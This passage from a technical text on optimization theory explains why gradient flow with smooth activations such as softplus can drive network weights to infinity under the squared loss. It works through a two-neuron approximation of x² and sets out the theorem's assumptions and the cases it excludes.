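With smooth activations, the weights can diverge even under the squared loss. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove that for activations such as tanh, softplus and GELU, gradient flow either converges to a point of zero gradient or goes to infinity. They also give conditions under which it must go to infinity.

Suppose the targets come from a polynomial of degree at least 2. A softplus network grows at most linearly along any ray of inputs, so it cannot equal x² everywhere, and with enough training points it cannot match x² on all of them either. But two neurons and an output bias can come as close as one likes:

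(4/h²) [σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2 log 2] ≈ x² − h²x⁴/24.

For inputs between −1 and 1, h = 0.1 gives an error of at most about 0.0004 with output weights of 400. Reducing the error a hundredfold requires output weights of 40,000. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, so any path along which the loss tends to zero must go to infinity.

The theorem assumes that the network is large enough and that the loss is already below some unspecified threshold. It also assumes that there are many training points relative to the size of the network, whereas the other results in this section concern data that can be fitted exactly in many ways. The divergence result does not hold for ReLU networks, which have a best fit at finite weights, or for training with weight decay. In experiments with Adam on polynomial targets, the parameter norm grew as the loss fell, without specially chosen initial weights.

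Kranz and colleagues left open whether the direction of the weights converges along these paths. A later theorem by Do and colleagues covers these activations and the squared loss, so the direction does converge.
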